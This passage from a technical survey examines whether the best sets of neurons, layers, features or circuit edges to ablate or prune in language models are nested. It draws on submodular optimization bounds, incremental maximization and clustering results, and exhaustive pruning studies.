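The greedy k-set therefore has at least 1 − 1/e, or 63.2%, of the best value. The greedy sequence doesn't depend on k, so the same ordering meets this bound at every size. The bound is tighter for small sets, where the best value is at most 1.33 times the greedy value for pairs, 1.42 times for triples and 1.54 times for sets of ten.

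A quantity called curvature can improve the guarantee. *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides what each component adds to all the others by its value alone, and defines curvature as 1 minus the smallest such ratio. It notes that curvature is zero exactly when f is additive. *Optimal approximation for submodular and supermodular optimization with bounded curvature* (2013) explains that when f has curvature c, greedy search achieves at least (1 − e^(−c))/c of the optimum. If every component still adds at least 80% of its own value when it comes last, c is at most 0.2 and the optimum is at most about 1.10 times what greedy search achieves.

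For the retention task, estimating curvature requires only two measurements per component: the performance with that component alone and the damage from ablating it in the intact model. The researcher still needs grounds to believe that f is submodular. If any component has a perfect backup, the curvature is 1 and the bound returns to 1.582.

Greedy search often does much better than its worst case. *Instance Specific Approximations for Submodular Maximization* (2021) found that it reached over 99% of the true optimum on a problem built from YouTube data and between 95% and 98% on one built from Uber data. These were coverage problems, so the figures don't predict how greedy search would do on a language model.

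### Orderings better than greedy

Greedy search does not always find the best ordering. Bienkowski and colleagues proved in 2026 that every monotone submodular function has an ordering for which the best set of any size k has at most 1.373 times the value of the first k elements. They also found a function for which every ordering has a ratio of at least 1.25 at some size, so the best possible guarantee lies between these numbers.

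Their example for 1.25 is a grid with five rows and four columns. The available sets are the five rows, with four cells each, and two of the columns, with five cells each. The value of a selection is the number of cells it covers. The best pair is the two columns, which cover 10 cells, and the best five sets are the rows, which cover all 20.

| First two sets in the ordering | Cells covered by two sets | Most cells five sets can then cover |
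|---|---|---|
| Both columns | 10 | 16 |
| One column and one row | 8 | 17 |
| Two rows | 8 | 20 |

An ordering that starts with both columns loses a factor of 20/16 = 1.25 at size 5, and any other ordering loses a factor of at least 10/8 = 1.25 at size 2.

To reach 1.373, their algorithm works towards one best set for several steps. It starts with a list of the best sets of every size and proceeds in phases. If the previous phase had a target of size j, the next target is the best set of the size k, larger than j, that maximises

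(OPT(k) − OPT(j)) / k.

The algorithm then adds the missing members of the target set, always choosing the one that helps most, until the ordering contains the whole set. Then it picks the next target.

In the grid, OPT is 5, 10, 12, 16 and 20 for sizes 1 to 5. Sizes 1 and 2 tie for the first target, with an average of 5 cells per set. If the algorithm picks size 2, it adds both columns. For the next target, the formula gives 0.67 at size 3, 1.5 at size 4, 2 at size 5 and 1.67 at size 6, so the algorithm adds the five rows. OPT is at most 1.25 times the value of this ordering at any size, and no other ordering has a lower maximum here. Ordinary greedy search produces the same ordering, so fixed targets help only in other cases.

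Staying with one target guarantees steady progress. If the target has ten members, none of them chosen yet, five steps close at least half of the gap to its value and ten steps close all of it. The argument for ordinary greedy search guarantees closing only 41% and 65% of the gap. But a long phase can do badly partway through. From the empty set, five steps towards the best 10-set guarantee half of OPT(10), while greedy search guarantees 67% of OPT(5), which is more if OPT(5) is already close to OPT(10). The formula therefore produces long phases only when OPT keeps rising fast enough.

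The algorithm needs OPT(k) at every size to choose its targets, and the members of each target to build the ordering. In general, finding these requires an exhaustive search. Bienkowski and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee a better result than greedy search, even at a single size, without evaluating an exponential number of sets. Their theorem shows that a good ordering exists, but doesn't give a practical way to find it in a large network. The algorithm can also use sets from an approximate search, but the 1.373 guarantee then doesn't apply.

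### Wider classes of functions

Without some restriction on f, there is no limit to how much a single ordering can lose. *Incremental Maximization via Continuization* (Disser, Klimm and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three elements. The first is worth 1 alone, and the other two are worth nothing until both are present, when they are worth M. An ordering that starts with either of those two is worth nothing at size 1, where the best set is worth 1. An ordering that starts with the first element is worth 1 at size 2, where the best set is worth M. Every ordering therefore falls short of the best set by a factor of at least M at one of these sizes, and M can be as large as we like.

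A condition called accountability excludes such cases by requiring every set of k elements to have a member whose removal lowers the set's value by at most 1/k of that value. Bernstein, Disser and Groß (2018), in *General Bounds for Incremental Maximization*, proved that if f is also monotone, and the value of a union of two sets never exceeds the sum of their values, then there is an ordering for which the best set of k elements is worth at most 2.618 times the first k elements, for every k. These conditions hold for every monotone submodular function that is zero on the empty set, and for many functions that are not submodular.

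Their ordering lists the members of the best sets of sizes 1, 3, 8, 21 and so on, each size about 2.618 times the one before. This works because accountability implies that the best value per element never rises as sets get larger, and that the members of each best set can be ordered so that the first i of k have at least i/k of the set's value.

For example, the first four places in the ordering contain the best single element and the best triple. At size 7, the ordering has at least the value of the best triple, which is at least 3/7 of OPT(7), so the ratio is at most 2.33. At size 8, the ordering also includes four members of the best 8-set, which have at least half that set's value, so the ratio is at most 2. The bound approaches 2.618 only at larger sizes.

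Disser and colleagues proved that no guarantee for this class can be better than 2.246, and they conjecture that 2.618 is the best possible. Greedy search has no bound for this class. Suppose a knapsack has room for either one large item worth 1.1 or ten small items worth 1 each. Once greedy search has picked a large item, no single small item raises the value of the best load, so it may keep picking other large items. Bernstein and colleagues proved that greedy search loses at most a factor of 2.313 for a narrower class, which includes choosing edges to contain a heavy matching (a set of edges with no shared endpoints).

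### Clustering

Facility location has its own bounds, stated as ratios of distances. *The price of incrementality in k-center clustering* (Kozma, 2026) studies the p-center problem, also called k-center, in which only the largest distance counts.

Suppose five towns lie on a line at about 0, 6.2, 16.2, 26.2 and 32.4 kilometres, and a planner wants to minimize the maximum distance from any town to its nearest center. The best site for one center is the middle town, which gives a maximum of 16.2 kilometres. The best sites for two are the second and fourth towns, which give a maximum of 10. A planner who starts in the middle and then adds a second center still has a maximum of 16.2, which is 1.62 times the optimum. A planner who starts at the second or fourth town has a maximum of 26.2 with one center, also 1.62 times the optimum. The exact ratio in both cases is the golden ratio, (1 + √5)/2.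 Starting at either end gives a maximum of twice the optimum with one center.

Another arrangement of five towns creates conflicts among three sizes and raises the loss from using a single ordering to a factor of about 1.802. Longer arrangements, in which the gaps between towns shrink from left to right, bring this factor as close to 2 as desired. To stay below the target ratio with k centers, a planner must use the first k−1 towns and leave out the k-th. So whichever town the planner chooses first, there is a size at which every set that stays below the target ratio leaves it out. ChatGPT found the three-size example and the general construction from a single prompt.

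A single ordering never has to lose more than a factor of 2 for k-center, because a simple method by Gonzalez always stays within that factor of the optimum. It starts from any point and repeatedly adds the point farthest from the current centers. Suppose that after k steps the farthest point is at distance D from its nearest center. That point and the k centers are then all at least D apart. Any choice of k centers must assign two of these k+1 points to the same center, so at least one of the two is D/2 or more away from it. A factor of 2 is therefore the best guarantee a single ordering can give for k-center, even with unlimited computation.

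The k-median problem, which adds up the distances, has looser bounds. *Oblivious Medians via Online Bidding*, by Chrobak, Kenyon and colleagues, proved that when the distances obey the triangle inequality, there is always an ordering whose total distance is at most 8 times the optimum for every k. *Better Bounds for Incremental Medians*, by Chrobak and Hurand, lowered this factor to 7.656 and gave a case in which no ordering achieves a factor below 2.01.

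A single ordering can have nearly twice the optimal total distance even when only two sizes conflict. Suppose each of five customers has a private site 0.2 kilometres away, and a central site is 1 kilometre from everyone. The best single site is the central one, with a total distance of 5, and the best five are the private ones, with a total of 1. An ordering that starts at a private site has a total of 9 instead of 5 with one site, and an ordering that starts at the centre has a total of 1.8 instead of 1 with five sites, so each is 1.8 times the optimum at one of the two sizes. With l customers and private sites at distance 1/l, the factor is 2 − 1/l.

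Chrobak and colleagues also asked how many extra sites an ordering needs to match the best k-set exactly. Listing the best sets of sizes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on matches it with fewer than 4k sites, and no fixed method can guarantee a factor smaller than 4. For example, the list matches the best five sites once it includes the best eight, which takes at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 sites. This argument assumes only monotonicity, so it also applies to networks where the loss from every ordering is unbounded.

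### Which ablation tasks the guarantees cover

The greedy bound applies to a task only if that task's own set function is submodular. Because damage and retention are dual, redundancy makes retention submodular and damage supermodular, while synergy does the reverse. The table assumes that performance is monotone and that the interactions are either all redundant or all synergistic.

| Interactions | Damage task | Retention task |
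|---|---|---|
| None | Price 1 | Price 1 |
| Redundancy only (performance is submodular) | No bound | Greedy at most 1.582, best ordering at most 1.373 |
| Synergy only (performance is supermodular) | Greedy at most 1.582, best ordering at most 1.373 | No bound |

A researcher can prune by following a retention ordering in reverse, and the same guarantee holds as long as the measure is the performance that remains. The guarantee doesn't cover greedy pruning, which can produce a different ordering.

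In the redundant toy network, shrinking c's weight makes the relative loss from using a single ordering arbitrarily large. If c's weight is lowered from 0.5 to w, greedy search for damage still starts with c, so its first two neurons do w damage. Ablating the redundant pair, a and b, does 1, which is 1/w times as much. That ratio is 2 at the original weight of 0.5 and 100 at a weight of 0.01. Changing the order doesn't help, because an ordering that starts with a or b does no damage at size 1. The synergistic toy network has the same problem in the retention task.

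Trained networks contain both redundancy and synergy, so neither task is likely to have an exactly submodular function. *Incremental-Decremental Maximization* (Disser, Klimm and colleagues, 2025) lists bounds that allow for this by using a submodularity ratio γ, which is 1 for submodular functions and smaller if a component can add more to a larger set. For monotone functions, the best set of any size scores at most e^γ/(e^γ − 1) times as much as the greedy set of that size. If no component's contribution can more than double as the set grows, γ is at least 0.5 and this factor is at most 2.54. If a component adds nothing at first and something later, as component a does in the damage task, γ is zero and the formula gives no bound.

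Ablating the name movers and backups in GPT-2 small together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their single effects, so γ is at most 1/1.9, or 0.53, for damage on that task. The formula therefore can't guarantee that a single ordering loses less than a factor of about 2.4. Other groups of heads could lower γ further.

All these bounds also require monotonicity, which fails when removing a component improves the model. Disser and colleagues' 2025 paper includes a submodular example in which the loss is unbounded without it. Suppose that one of 100 components fixes performance at 1 whenever it is kept. Without it, each of the other 99 adds 0.1, so together they reach 9.9. An ordering that starts with this component stays at 1, even at size 99, where 9.9 is possible. Any other ordering has 0.1 at size 1, where 1 is possible. Every ordering therefore falls short of the best set of some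 size by a factor of at least 9.9, and with more components this factor can grow without limit.

### Score prefixes

The greedy guarantees don't extend to rankings that score each neuron only once, because greedy search measures the remaining candidates again after every choice. Suppose a function worth 1.1 depends on a chain of ten neurons, and ablating any one of them destroys it. Nine other functions, worth 1 each, depend on one neuron each. The ten highest scores all belong to the chain, but ablating the whole chain does only 1.1 damage. Greedy search picks one neuron from the chain and then the nine outside it, for a total damage of 10.1. This is about 9.2 times the damage from ablating the ten highest-scoring neurons, even though the damage function is submodular.

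With a chain of k neurons, the loss can approach a factor of k. If the function is monotone and submodular, the loss can't exceed a factor of k, because the prefix contains the best single component and any k components together have at most k times its value.

In the retention task, k interchangeable copies of one useful neuron cause the same loss if each neuron is scored by keeping only that neuron. If neurons are instead scored by ablating them one at a time in the intact model, each copy scores zero, so the ranking may leave out the whole group.

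Some work on language models treats a score ranking as if it were greedy search. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) adds random noise to a model's input and ranks neurons by how much their activations change. It assumes "greedy optimality", meaning that the most critical neurons tend to be near the top of this ranking. The assumption makes the search feasible in models with billions of parameters, but the 1.582 bound doesn't support it because the method scores each neuron separately.

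Scores from ablating one neuron at a time can also be too noisy to rank neurons. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) ablated 50 groups of 100 neurons in a model with 250,880 MLP neurons and measured the loss on the model's written reasoning. Ablating a whole group raised the loss in 90% of cases, but adding up the effects of ablating each neuron alone predicted a lower loss for all 50 groups. The median effect of ablating one neuron was about a quarter of the estimated measurement error, and rankings from two halves of the data had a correlation of 0.059. The mismatch is therefore weak evidence of interactions between neurons, but it shows that these scores could not be used to predict even whether removing a group would lower or raise the loss.

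## Exhaustive tests on layers and neurons

Greedy search can show that the best sets don't nest, but confirming that they do requires measuring every set of each size. A few research groups have done this in language models, always with few components, such as the 12 layers of an older model, pairs of neighbouring layers in newer ones, or a dozen neurons. Most were studying which layers to prune or how many neurons are needed to produce an effect, but some of their results also show whether the best sets nest.

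### Pairs of layers in BERT and RoBERTa

Peer and colleagues assumed nesting because it makes pruning convenient. With one greedy ordering of the layers, a user can choose any model size by removing layers in that order, without a new search. Peer and colleagues checked the assumption on every pair of layers in BERT, as described earlier, and in RoBERTa, a later model with the same number of layers.

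On BERT, greedy search found the best pair on five tasks: SST-2 (sentiment), CoLA (grammar), STS-B (similarity), and RTE and MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another). It narrowly missed the best pair on three: QQP and MRPC (paraphrase) and QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question).

One of the RoBERTa results also suggests that the best sets of layers to remove are not nested. On STS-B, greedy search did slightly worse than removing the last two layers. Greedy search starts with the best single layer to remove and then finds the best pair that includes it. Since the last two layers were a better pair, the best single layer was neither of them, and the best pair does not include it.

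For larger sets, Peer and colleagues compared greedy search only with removing the last layers. On RTE, BERT scored 63.5% without its last six layers and 60.6% without the six that greedy search chose. This doesn't show another failure of greedy search, because the search chose its layers on part of the training data and the scores come from separate data. The greedy set could still be the best one on the data used to choose it.

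### Every set of up to six layer groups

Su and colleagues ran the largest exhaustive study, measuring about 53,000 pruned models. To keep the number of sets manageable, they grouped neighbouring layers into pairs and removed whole pairs, without retraining. In the smallest model, they also tested every set of up to three single layers.

They summarise departures from additivity with an interaction share. This is the average difference between a set's loss increase and the sum of the increases from ablating each member alone, as a percentage of the average loss increase.

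| Model | Groups | Most groups removed | Interaction share for pairs | Interaction share for the largest sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14 | 6 | 21% | 50% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 17 | 6 | 15% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 6 | 7% | 25% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 4 | 11% | 22% |

Few rankings of layers are likely to meet the score-gap condition, because it depends on the largest difference at each size, which can be much bigger than the average.

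To find out where the differences come from, Su and colleagues split c(S) into one term for each subset of S. A single group's term is its own loss increase. A pair's term is

μ({i, j}) = c({i, j}) − c({i}) − c({j}),

and a larger set's term is whatever the terms of its smaller subsets leave unexplained. In the three-component table from earlier, the single terms are 6, 5 and 4, the pair terms are −4, −2 and 0, and the term for all three is 3. Together they add up to the total damage of 12.

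In the real models, the pair terms have opposite signs for two kinds of group. Three to five groups in each model, usually including the first ones, are critical, meaning that removing any one of them alone more than doubles the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss). The pair terms between critical groups are large and negative, because once removing one has made the model fail, removing another can't make it much worse.

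No best set for pruning contains a critical group, but these groups make any prediction that uses only single and pair terms badly wrong. Suppose removing any one of four critical groups does 5 units of damage and removing any two does 6, so each pair term is 6 − 5 − 5 = −4. The four single terms and six pair terms add up to 20 − 24 = −4, which predicts that removing all four groups would improve the model. When Su and colleagues chose sets using this kind of prediction, the results were 189 to 226,000 times worse than the best sets.

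Among the remaining groups, removing two that are close together does more damage than removing each one separately would in total. The extra damage falls by about half in Gemma-3-4B and by about a quarter in Llama-3.1-8B for each additional group of distance between the two, and it is close to zero when they are more than about ten layers apart.

This can break nesting in the same way as the towns along a road. Suppose five groups are in a row. Removing group 3 alone does 0.8 units of damage, removing group 2 or 4 alone does 1, and removing group 1 or 5 alone does 2. Removing two neighbours does an extra 0.5, and removing two groups that are two places apart does an extra 0.1. The best single group to remove is 3. Removing it with 2 or 4 does 2.3 units of damage, but removing 2 and 4 does only 2.1, so the best pair leaves out group 3. Three of the seven misses by SLEB, the greedy method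 described earlier, were of this kind, because the group it had removed too early lay between two runs of removed groups.

The extra damage doesn't seem to be a side effect of skipping layers, because it remained when Su and colleagues replaced each removed group's update with its average. Self-repair doesn't explain it either, because the share of a removed update that later layers restored had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with the pair terms, compared with 0.72 for distance. The researchers found partial support for one explanation, that nearby layers compute similar things, but only in some of the models.

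Removing groups that are close together does a lot of damage, so every best set of four or more groups consists of two or three separate runs. Removing the best contiguous block of the same size gave a perplexity 18% to 588% higher than removing the best set. Score prefixes also do badly, because the groups that do the least damage when removed alone tend to be close together. Removing the four lowest-scoring groups gave a perplexity 33% above that of the best set of four in Qwen3-1.7B and 581% above it in Gemma-3-4B.

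### Where nesting fails in these models

SLEB missed the best set at seven of 20 sizes. Su and colleagues ran SLEB on the same stored losses they used to find the best sets, so the greedy test applies, and the first miss in any model shows that its best sets are not nested.

They show the best sets only at the largest size for each model, but other details help locate two of the failures. Their refined search starts from a greedy set and then tries shifting its members. It did better than SLEB on Gemma-3-4B, so SLEB must have missed at least one best set there, and nesting fails somewhere between two and six groups.

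The refined search found the best set in every run at 16 sizes and in some runs at two more. The remaining two sizes appear to be three and four groups in Qwen3-14B, where swapping one removed group for a kept one can't improve SLEB's set. If so, the best triple differs from SLEB's triple in at least two groups, so it can't contain SLEB's pair. Nesting would then fail at size 3 if SLEB's pair is the best pair, and at size 2 if it isn't.

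These failures concern the loss on only 16 short passages, so a failure by a narrow margin might disappear with more text.

The same stored values cover every set up to the largest size, so they could also show whether the most damaging sets nest. Su and colleagues studied only pruning and didn't report this.

### How repair changes the best sets

Su and colleagues also measured the sets after a repair called ReplaceMe. For each group of consecutive removed layers, ReplaceMe takes the MLP output of the last layer before the group. It then fits a linear map from that output to best reproduce the vector the intact model would have had after the group. ReplaceMe usually merges this map into the earlier layer's weights, so the repair doesn't make the pruned model larger.

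One map covers a whole run, so it absorbs much of the interaction among the run's layers. A second run needs its own map, and ReplaceMe fits each map as if the rest of the network were intact. Repair therefore favours removing one long run. At the largest sizes, repair lowered the interaction share by about a fifth to a half. A contiguous block was the best repaired set at 9 of 18 sizes and came within 5% of the best at 13.

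In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the best six groups to remove without repair gave a perplexity of 84.2, which repair lowered to 44.1. The best six to remove with repair gave 35.1. In Qwen3-14B, the best four groups to remove without repair gave a perplexity of 23.1, which repair raised to 25.6. The best four to remove with repair gave 19.1.

Repair can also restore nesting. Su and colleagues ran a greedy search that repairs each candidate before measuring it. The search found the best repaired set at every size they searched, so the best repaired sets nest up to six groups in Qwen3-1.7B and up to four in Qwen3-14B. Without repair, the best sets in Qwen3-14B apparently do not nest on the same text.

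In the other two models, the greedy search with repair missed some of the best sets, so nesting still fails. But using a single ordering raised perplexity only slightly, to at most 0.2% above the best in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.4% above it in Gemma-3-4B. All these results come from pools that exclude the critical groups.

The best set of layers to remove also depends on the measure, because layers that matter little for one measure can matter for another. Su and colleagues removed eight of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, chosen to keep perplexity low on Wikipedia text, and the repaired model scored 27% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. When they ran the same search with MMLU questions instead, the model scored 67.6%, close to the intact model's 68.4%.

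### When single-layer scores stop working

*EvoP* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) searched every set of layers in TinyLlama, which has 22, and tested larger removals than the other studies. It compared SLEB with the best set on the same text. SLEB matched the best perplexity when it removed less than about 35% of the layers, or at most seven, and fell behind after that. If the match was exact at every size, the best sets nest up to seven layers and stop nesting soon after. However, the comparison is between perplexity curves, where a very small gap would be hard to see.

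In *EvoPress*, Sieberling, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2025) tested how well scores for single layers predict the effect of removing several layers together from Llama-3-8B. They removed random sets of two, four and six layers and compared each result with the average perplexity from removing the same layers one at a time. The average was a strong predictor for small sets but became less reliable as the sets grew. They also tested scores that compare a layer's output with its input, using sets of 8, 10 and 12 layers, and these scores were much less accurate at the larger sizes.

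The effect on pruning is large in Mistral-7B, which also has 32 layers. The next table shows its perplexity on Wikipedia text after removing layers chosen in two ways. The first method picks the layers that do the least harm when removed alone. The second is Sieberling and colleagues' evolutionary search, which repeatedly makes small changes to a set of layers and keeps those that help. The intact model's perplexity is 4.8.

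| Layers removed | Lowest single costs | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 14.9 | 9.5 |
| 12 | 440 | 21.6 |
| 16 | 5,242 | 109 |

The eight layers that do the least damage when removed individually are layers 8 to 15, which are consecutive. This fits Su and colleagues' finding that such layers tend to be close together and that removing them as a group does a lot of damage. Evolutionary search isn't guaranteed to find the best set, so the true gap between the ranking's set and the best one could be even larger than measured.

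Removing more parts can also reduce the damage. In one example, Sieberling and colleagues found that removing a set of parts from Llama-3-8B raised perplexity from 5.5 to 188, while removing further parts as well lowered it to 24.4. Damage is therefore not monotone in this model, and the bounds on what a single ordering loses don't apply to it.

Sieberling and colleagues exhaustively tested all 8,008 ways of removing six of the 16 pairs of neighbouring layers in Llama-3-8B. Their evolutionary search found the best of these after evaluating only 56. Because the exhaustive test covered only one size of set, it can't show whether the best sets of different sizes nest.

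*Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found much less benefit from searching. It compared seven methods for choosing seven or nine layers to remove from each of three 8-billion-parameter models. The simplest method ranked layers by the damage from removing each one alone, and the others included greedy and evolutionary searches. The table shows how much higher perplexity was with the simple ranking than with the best of the seven methods, measured on test passages from C4, a large collection of web text.

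| Model | Seven layers removed | Nine layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.1% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12% | 25% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the text and the performance measure used to choose layers affect the result more than the search method does. However, they did not find the true best sets, so the ranking could be further from the optimum than it appears from these figures.

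The studies seem to disagree partly because they didn't test all the same models, and a ranking that works for one model may fail badly for another. In Llama-3-8B, Sieberling and colleagues also found that the simple ranking was competitive. Using it to remove a quarter of the model gave a lower perplexity on C4 than their evolutionary search did (20.8 against 22.8), but a higher one on Wikipedia text (16.6 against 14.0). The very large shortfalls occurred in Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-4B, which Kim and colleagues didn't test.

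Two search methods can also produce models that perform almost equally on one kind of text but very differently on another. When Kim and colleagues removed nine layers from Llama-3.1-8B, greedy search reached a perplexity of 21.7 on C4. Beam search, which keeps the five best partial sets at each step instead of one, reached 21.3. On Wikipedia text, the greedy model had a perplexity of 34.8 and the beam search model had 17.9. These scores are on test text, so they can't show a failure of nesting under the greedy test.

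### Every subset of 12 neurons

The only exhaustive tests on neurons cover small groups that the researcher selected in advance. Yavuz measured all 4,096 subsets of such 12-neuron groups on two kinds of question.

In the first kind, Qwen3-0.6B had to choose a country's capital from two options. Setting all 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the gap between the two options' logits by 27%. The neurons' effects were almost exactly additive. The sum of their individual effects accounted for 99% of the variation between subsets (R² = 0.99), and no pair had an interaction above Yavuz's threshold. In a group like this, the score prefix should be the best set, or close to it, at every size, although neurons with nearly equal scores could still change places.

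These neurons, however, appear to depend little on which question is asked. Their activations were nearly constant, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical difference of 0.12 from their average on other questions. When Yavuz replaced these activations with those from other capital questions, the gap barely changed. Like component A in the background example, the neurons look important only because zero ablation removes a constant signal. The clearest case of additive neurons therefore shows little about neurons that carry information specific to the input.

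The second kind of question needs two steps. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", the model has to get from the film to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with their values from the simpler question of who the main character is. In most cases this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, Simba, to the correct one.

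These effects were less additive. The typical R² was 0.90 in Qwen3-1.7B, 0.89 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.84 in Gemma-3-1B. On average, a subset had about 80% of the effect that the single scores predicted. Only variation around this average matters for nesting, because a uniform reduction doesn't change which set comes first.

Even with an R² of 0.90, the predicted and measured effects can also differ considerably on which sets are best. Most of the variation among the 4,096 subsets may come simply from their size, since replacing more neurons usually has a larger effect, but nesting depends on comparing sets of the same size. For example, if the 12 single scores have a standard deviation of half their average, only 20% of the variation in their sums is between sets of equal size. If the unexplained 10% of the variation in the measured effects is all between sets of equal size, the single scores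 explain only about 64% of the variation among those sets.

Large interactions between two neurons were rare, occurring in 4 of 726 pairs in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 726 in Llama-3.2-1B and 11 of 660 in Gemma-3-1B. But one large interaction can change which set is best, and many interactions below the threshold can add up in larger sets.

Yavuz also looked for the smallest set of neurons that made the model prefer the intermediate answer. For the Lion King question, this took four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B. Across the three models, replacing all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two sets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. So a list of neurons that changes an answer may be one of several that would. The separate sets don't refute nesting, because both can be effective without either being the best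 of its size.

Such alternatives were more common when the model's confidence in its answer was lower. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the original gap was below 4 logits, but in only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs a separate test.

The study reports how strong the best subsets are but not whether they nest. The measurements are public, so anyone could check whether the best subset of each size for a given question contains the best smaller ones. The answer might remain unclear for some questions, because measurement noise of up to half a logit could hide which subset is best.

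Even a clear result would probably make nesting look more common than it is, because the 12 neurons were chosen for their individual effects. Yavuz notes that this selection method may miss neurons that matter only in combination. For example, it would have excluded both of the redundant neurons, a and b, in the earlier toy network.

### Learned features

No published study appears to have measured the effect of removing every subset of a group of learned features. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) came closest in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features of a sparse autoencoder and removed random subsets of them, keeping everything else fixed. They measured 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets, used 256 to fit a model of the effects and tested its predictions on the other 128.

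Across three language models and six behaviours, an additive model predicted most of the variation, with an average rank correlation of 0.978 between predicted and measured effects. Adding a term for each pair of features raised this to 0.996 and improved the ranking in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. The additive model was much less accurate when the researchers combined features to steer a language model's answers to hard exam questions. The correlation was then 0.587 without pair terms and 0.779 with them.

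The effects of removal were additive partly because the units were features. Ma and colleagues divided the same activity into 16 arbitrary mixtures of the features and removed those instead. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the additive model typically left about 12% of the variation unexplained for the mixtures, compared with 2% for the features.

These results suggest that score rankings may work better for features than for layers, but they don't show that the best sets of features nest. Sixteen features form 560 sets of three, and a random sample of 384 sets of all sizes includes about three of those 560. Ma and colleagues prove that a small unexplained share limits how badly an additive model misorders randomly chosen sets on average. The model could still rank the wrong set first at a particular size.

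Other researchers have ablated features jointly without comparing sets of the same size. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, measures the effect of ablating the 50 features with the highest ablation scores, first one at a time and then together. This can show whether the individual effects add up to the joint effect for that set, but not whether a different set of 50 features would do more damage.

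An exhaustive test on features looks feasible. Testing every subset of 12 features would take 4,096 measurements per prompt, as many as Yavuz made for each group of neurons. Testing every subset of the 16 features that Ma and colleagues used would take 16 times as many.

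## Circuits: choosing edges for a given size

In the exhaustive studies of layers and neurons, researchers could choose any set of a given size, but a circuit's edges must form complete routes from the network's input to its output. This requirement can stop the best circuits from nesting even when the edges don't interact.

### Scoring, selection and faithfulness

*MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (2025) defines a circuit as a set of nodes and edges in a network's computation graph. The nodes are usually attention heads and MLPs. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately.

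Most methods search for a circuit by scoring every edge, usually with a form of attribution patching, and then using the scores to select edges. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced a widely used scoring method called EAP-IG. It averages the gradient over several blends of the original and corrupted prompts, so an important edge no longer scores zero just because the gradient is zero at the original prompt.

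To test a circuit, Hanna and colleagues run the model on the original prompt, but let every edge outside the circuit carry its value from the corrupted prompt. Let m be the circuit's performance, b the intact model's performance on the original prompts and b′ its performance on the corrupted ones. Then

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′).

On the name task, b is a gap of 3.80 logits and b′ is 0.03, so a circuit with a gap of 3.23 has a faithfulness of 0.85. Faithfulness can exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out edges that lower the model's performance.

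"Best" can therefore mean two things. A researcher looking for the edges that help most wants the highest faithfulness, while one who wants to explain what the model does wants a faithfulness close to 1, and so needs the harmful edges too. The benchmark has a measure for each aim. If C_k is the circuit that contains a proportion k of the edges, and f is faithfulness, the measures are

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1.

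CPR (circuit performance ratio) is the average faithfulness over all sizes, and higher is better. CMD (circuit-model distance) is the average distance of faithfulness from 1, and lower is better. Neither formula requires each circuit in the series to contain the one before.

### Connectivity breaks nesting

Suppose a network has a direct edge from input to output, with a score of 4, and a second route through a node M, with two edges that score 3 each. The scores are exactly additive, but a circuit may not contain dead ends.

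| Edges | Best connected circuit | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the direct edge | 4 |
| 2 | both edges through M | 6 |
| 3 | all three edges | 10 |

The best two-edge circuit doesn't contain the best one-edge circuit, and there are no ties, so the best circuits don't nest. Additive scores guarantee nesting when every set is allowed, or when the allowed sets form a matroid. Connected circuits don't form a matroid, because adding either edge through M to the direct edge doesn't make an allowed pair.

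Another description of the problem allows every set but counts only the edges on complete routes. The two edges through M then score nothing separately but 6 together, like the synergistic neurons in the earlier toy network. A single ordering loses more when routes are longer. If the second route had ten edges that scored 3 each, the best set of ten edges would score 30. An ordering that starts with the direct edge would score only 4 with ten edges, which is 7.5 times lower. Any other ordering would score nothing with one edge, instead of 4.

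### Selection rules

The simplest rule, plain top-n, sorts the edges by absolute score, takes the first n and removes dead ends until none remain. The circuits nest as n grows because adding edges can't break a complete route, but their sizes can jump because an edge is kept only if the rest of its route is also among the first n.

Hanna and colleagues instead grow the circuit backwards from the output. At each step, they add the edge with the highest absolute score among those leading into a node already in the circuit. Every node then has a path to the output but may still lack one from the input. On a subject-verb agreement task with simple attribution scores, removing the dead ends left nothing of the 100- and 200-edge circuits and cut the 1,000-edge circuit to 807 edges. Growing from the output still gave more faithful circuits than plain top-n. It also produces nested circuits, since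 each step adds one edge to the previous circuit. Hanna and colleagues call the rule greedy, but it uses fixed scores, so the bounds on greedy search don't cover it.

*MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) adds whole routes to the circuit. It takes the highest-scoring edge not yet included and, of the routes from input to output that pass through that edge, adds the one with the highest total score. These circuits nest and have no dead ends, but the method can't produce circuits of every size. In a network trained to find shortest paths in graphs, it recovered the ten-edge circuit that theory predicts, out of 18,240 edges.

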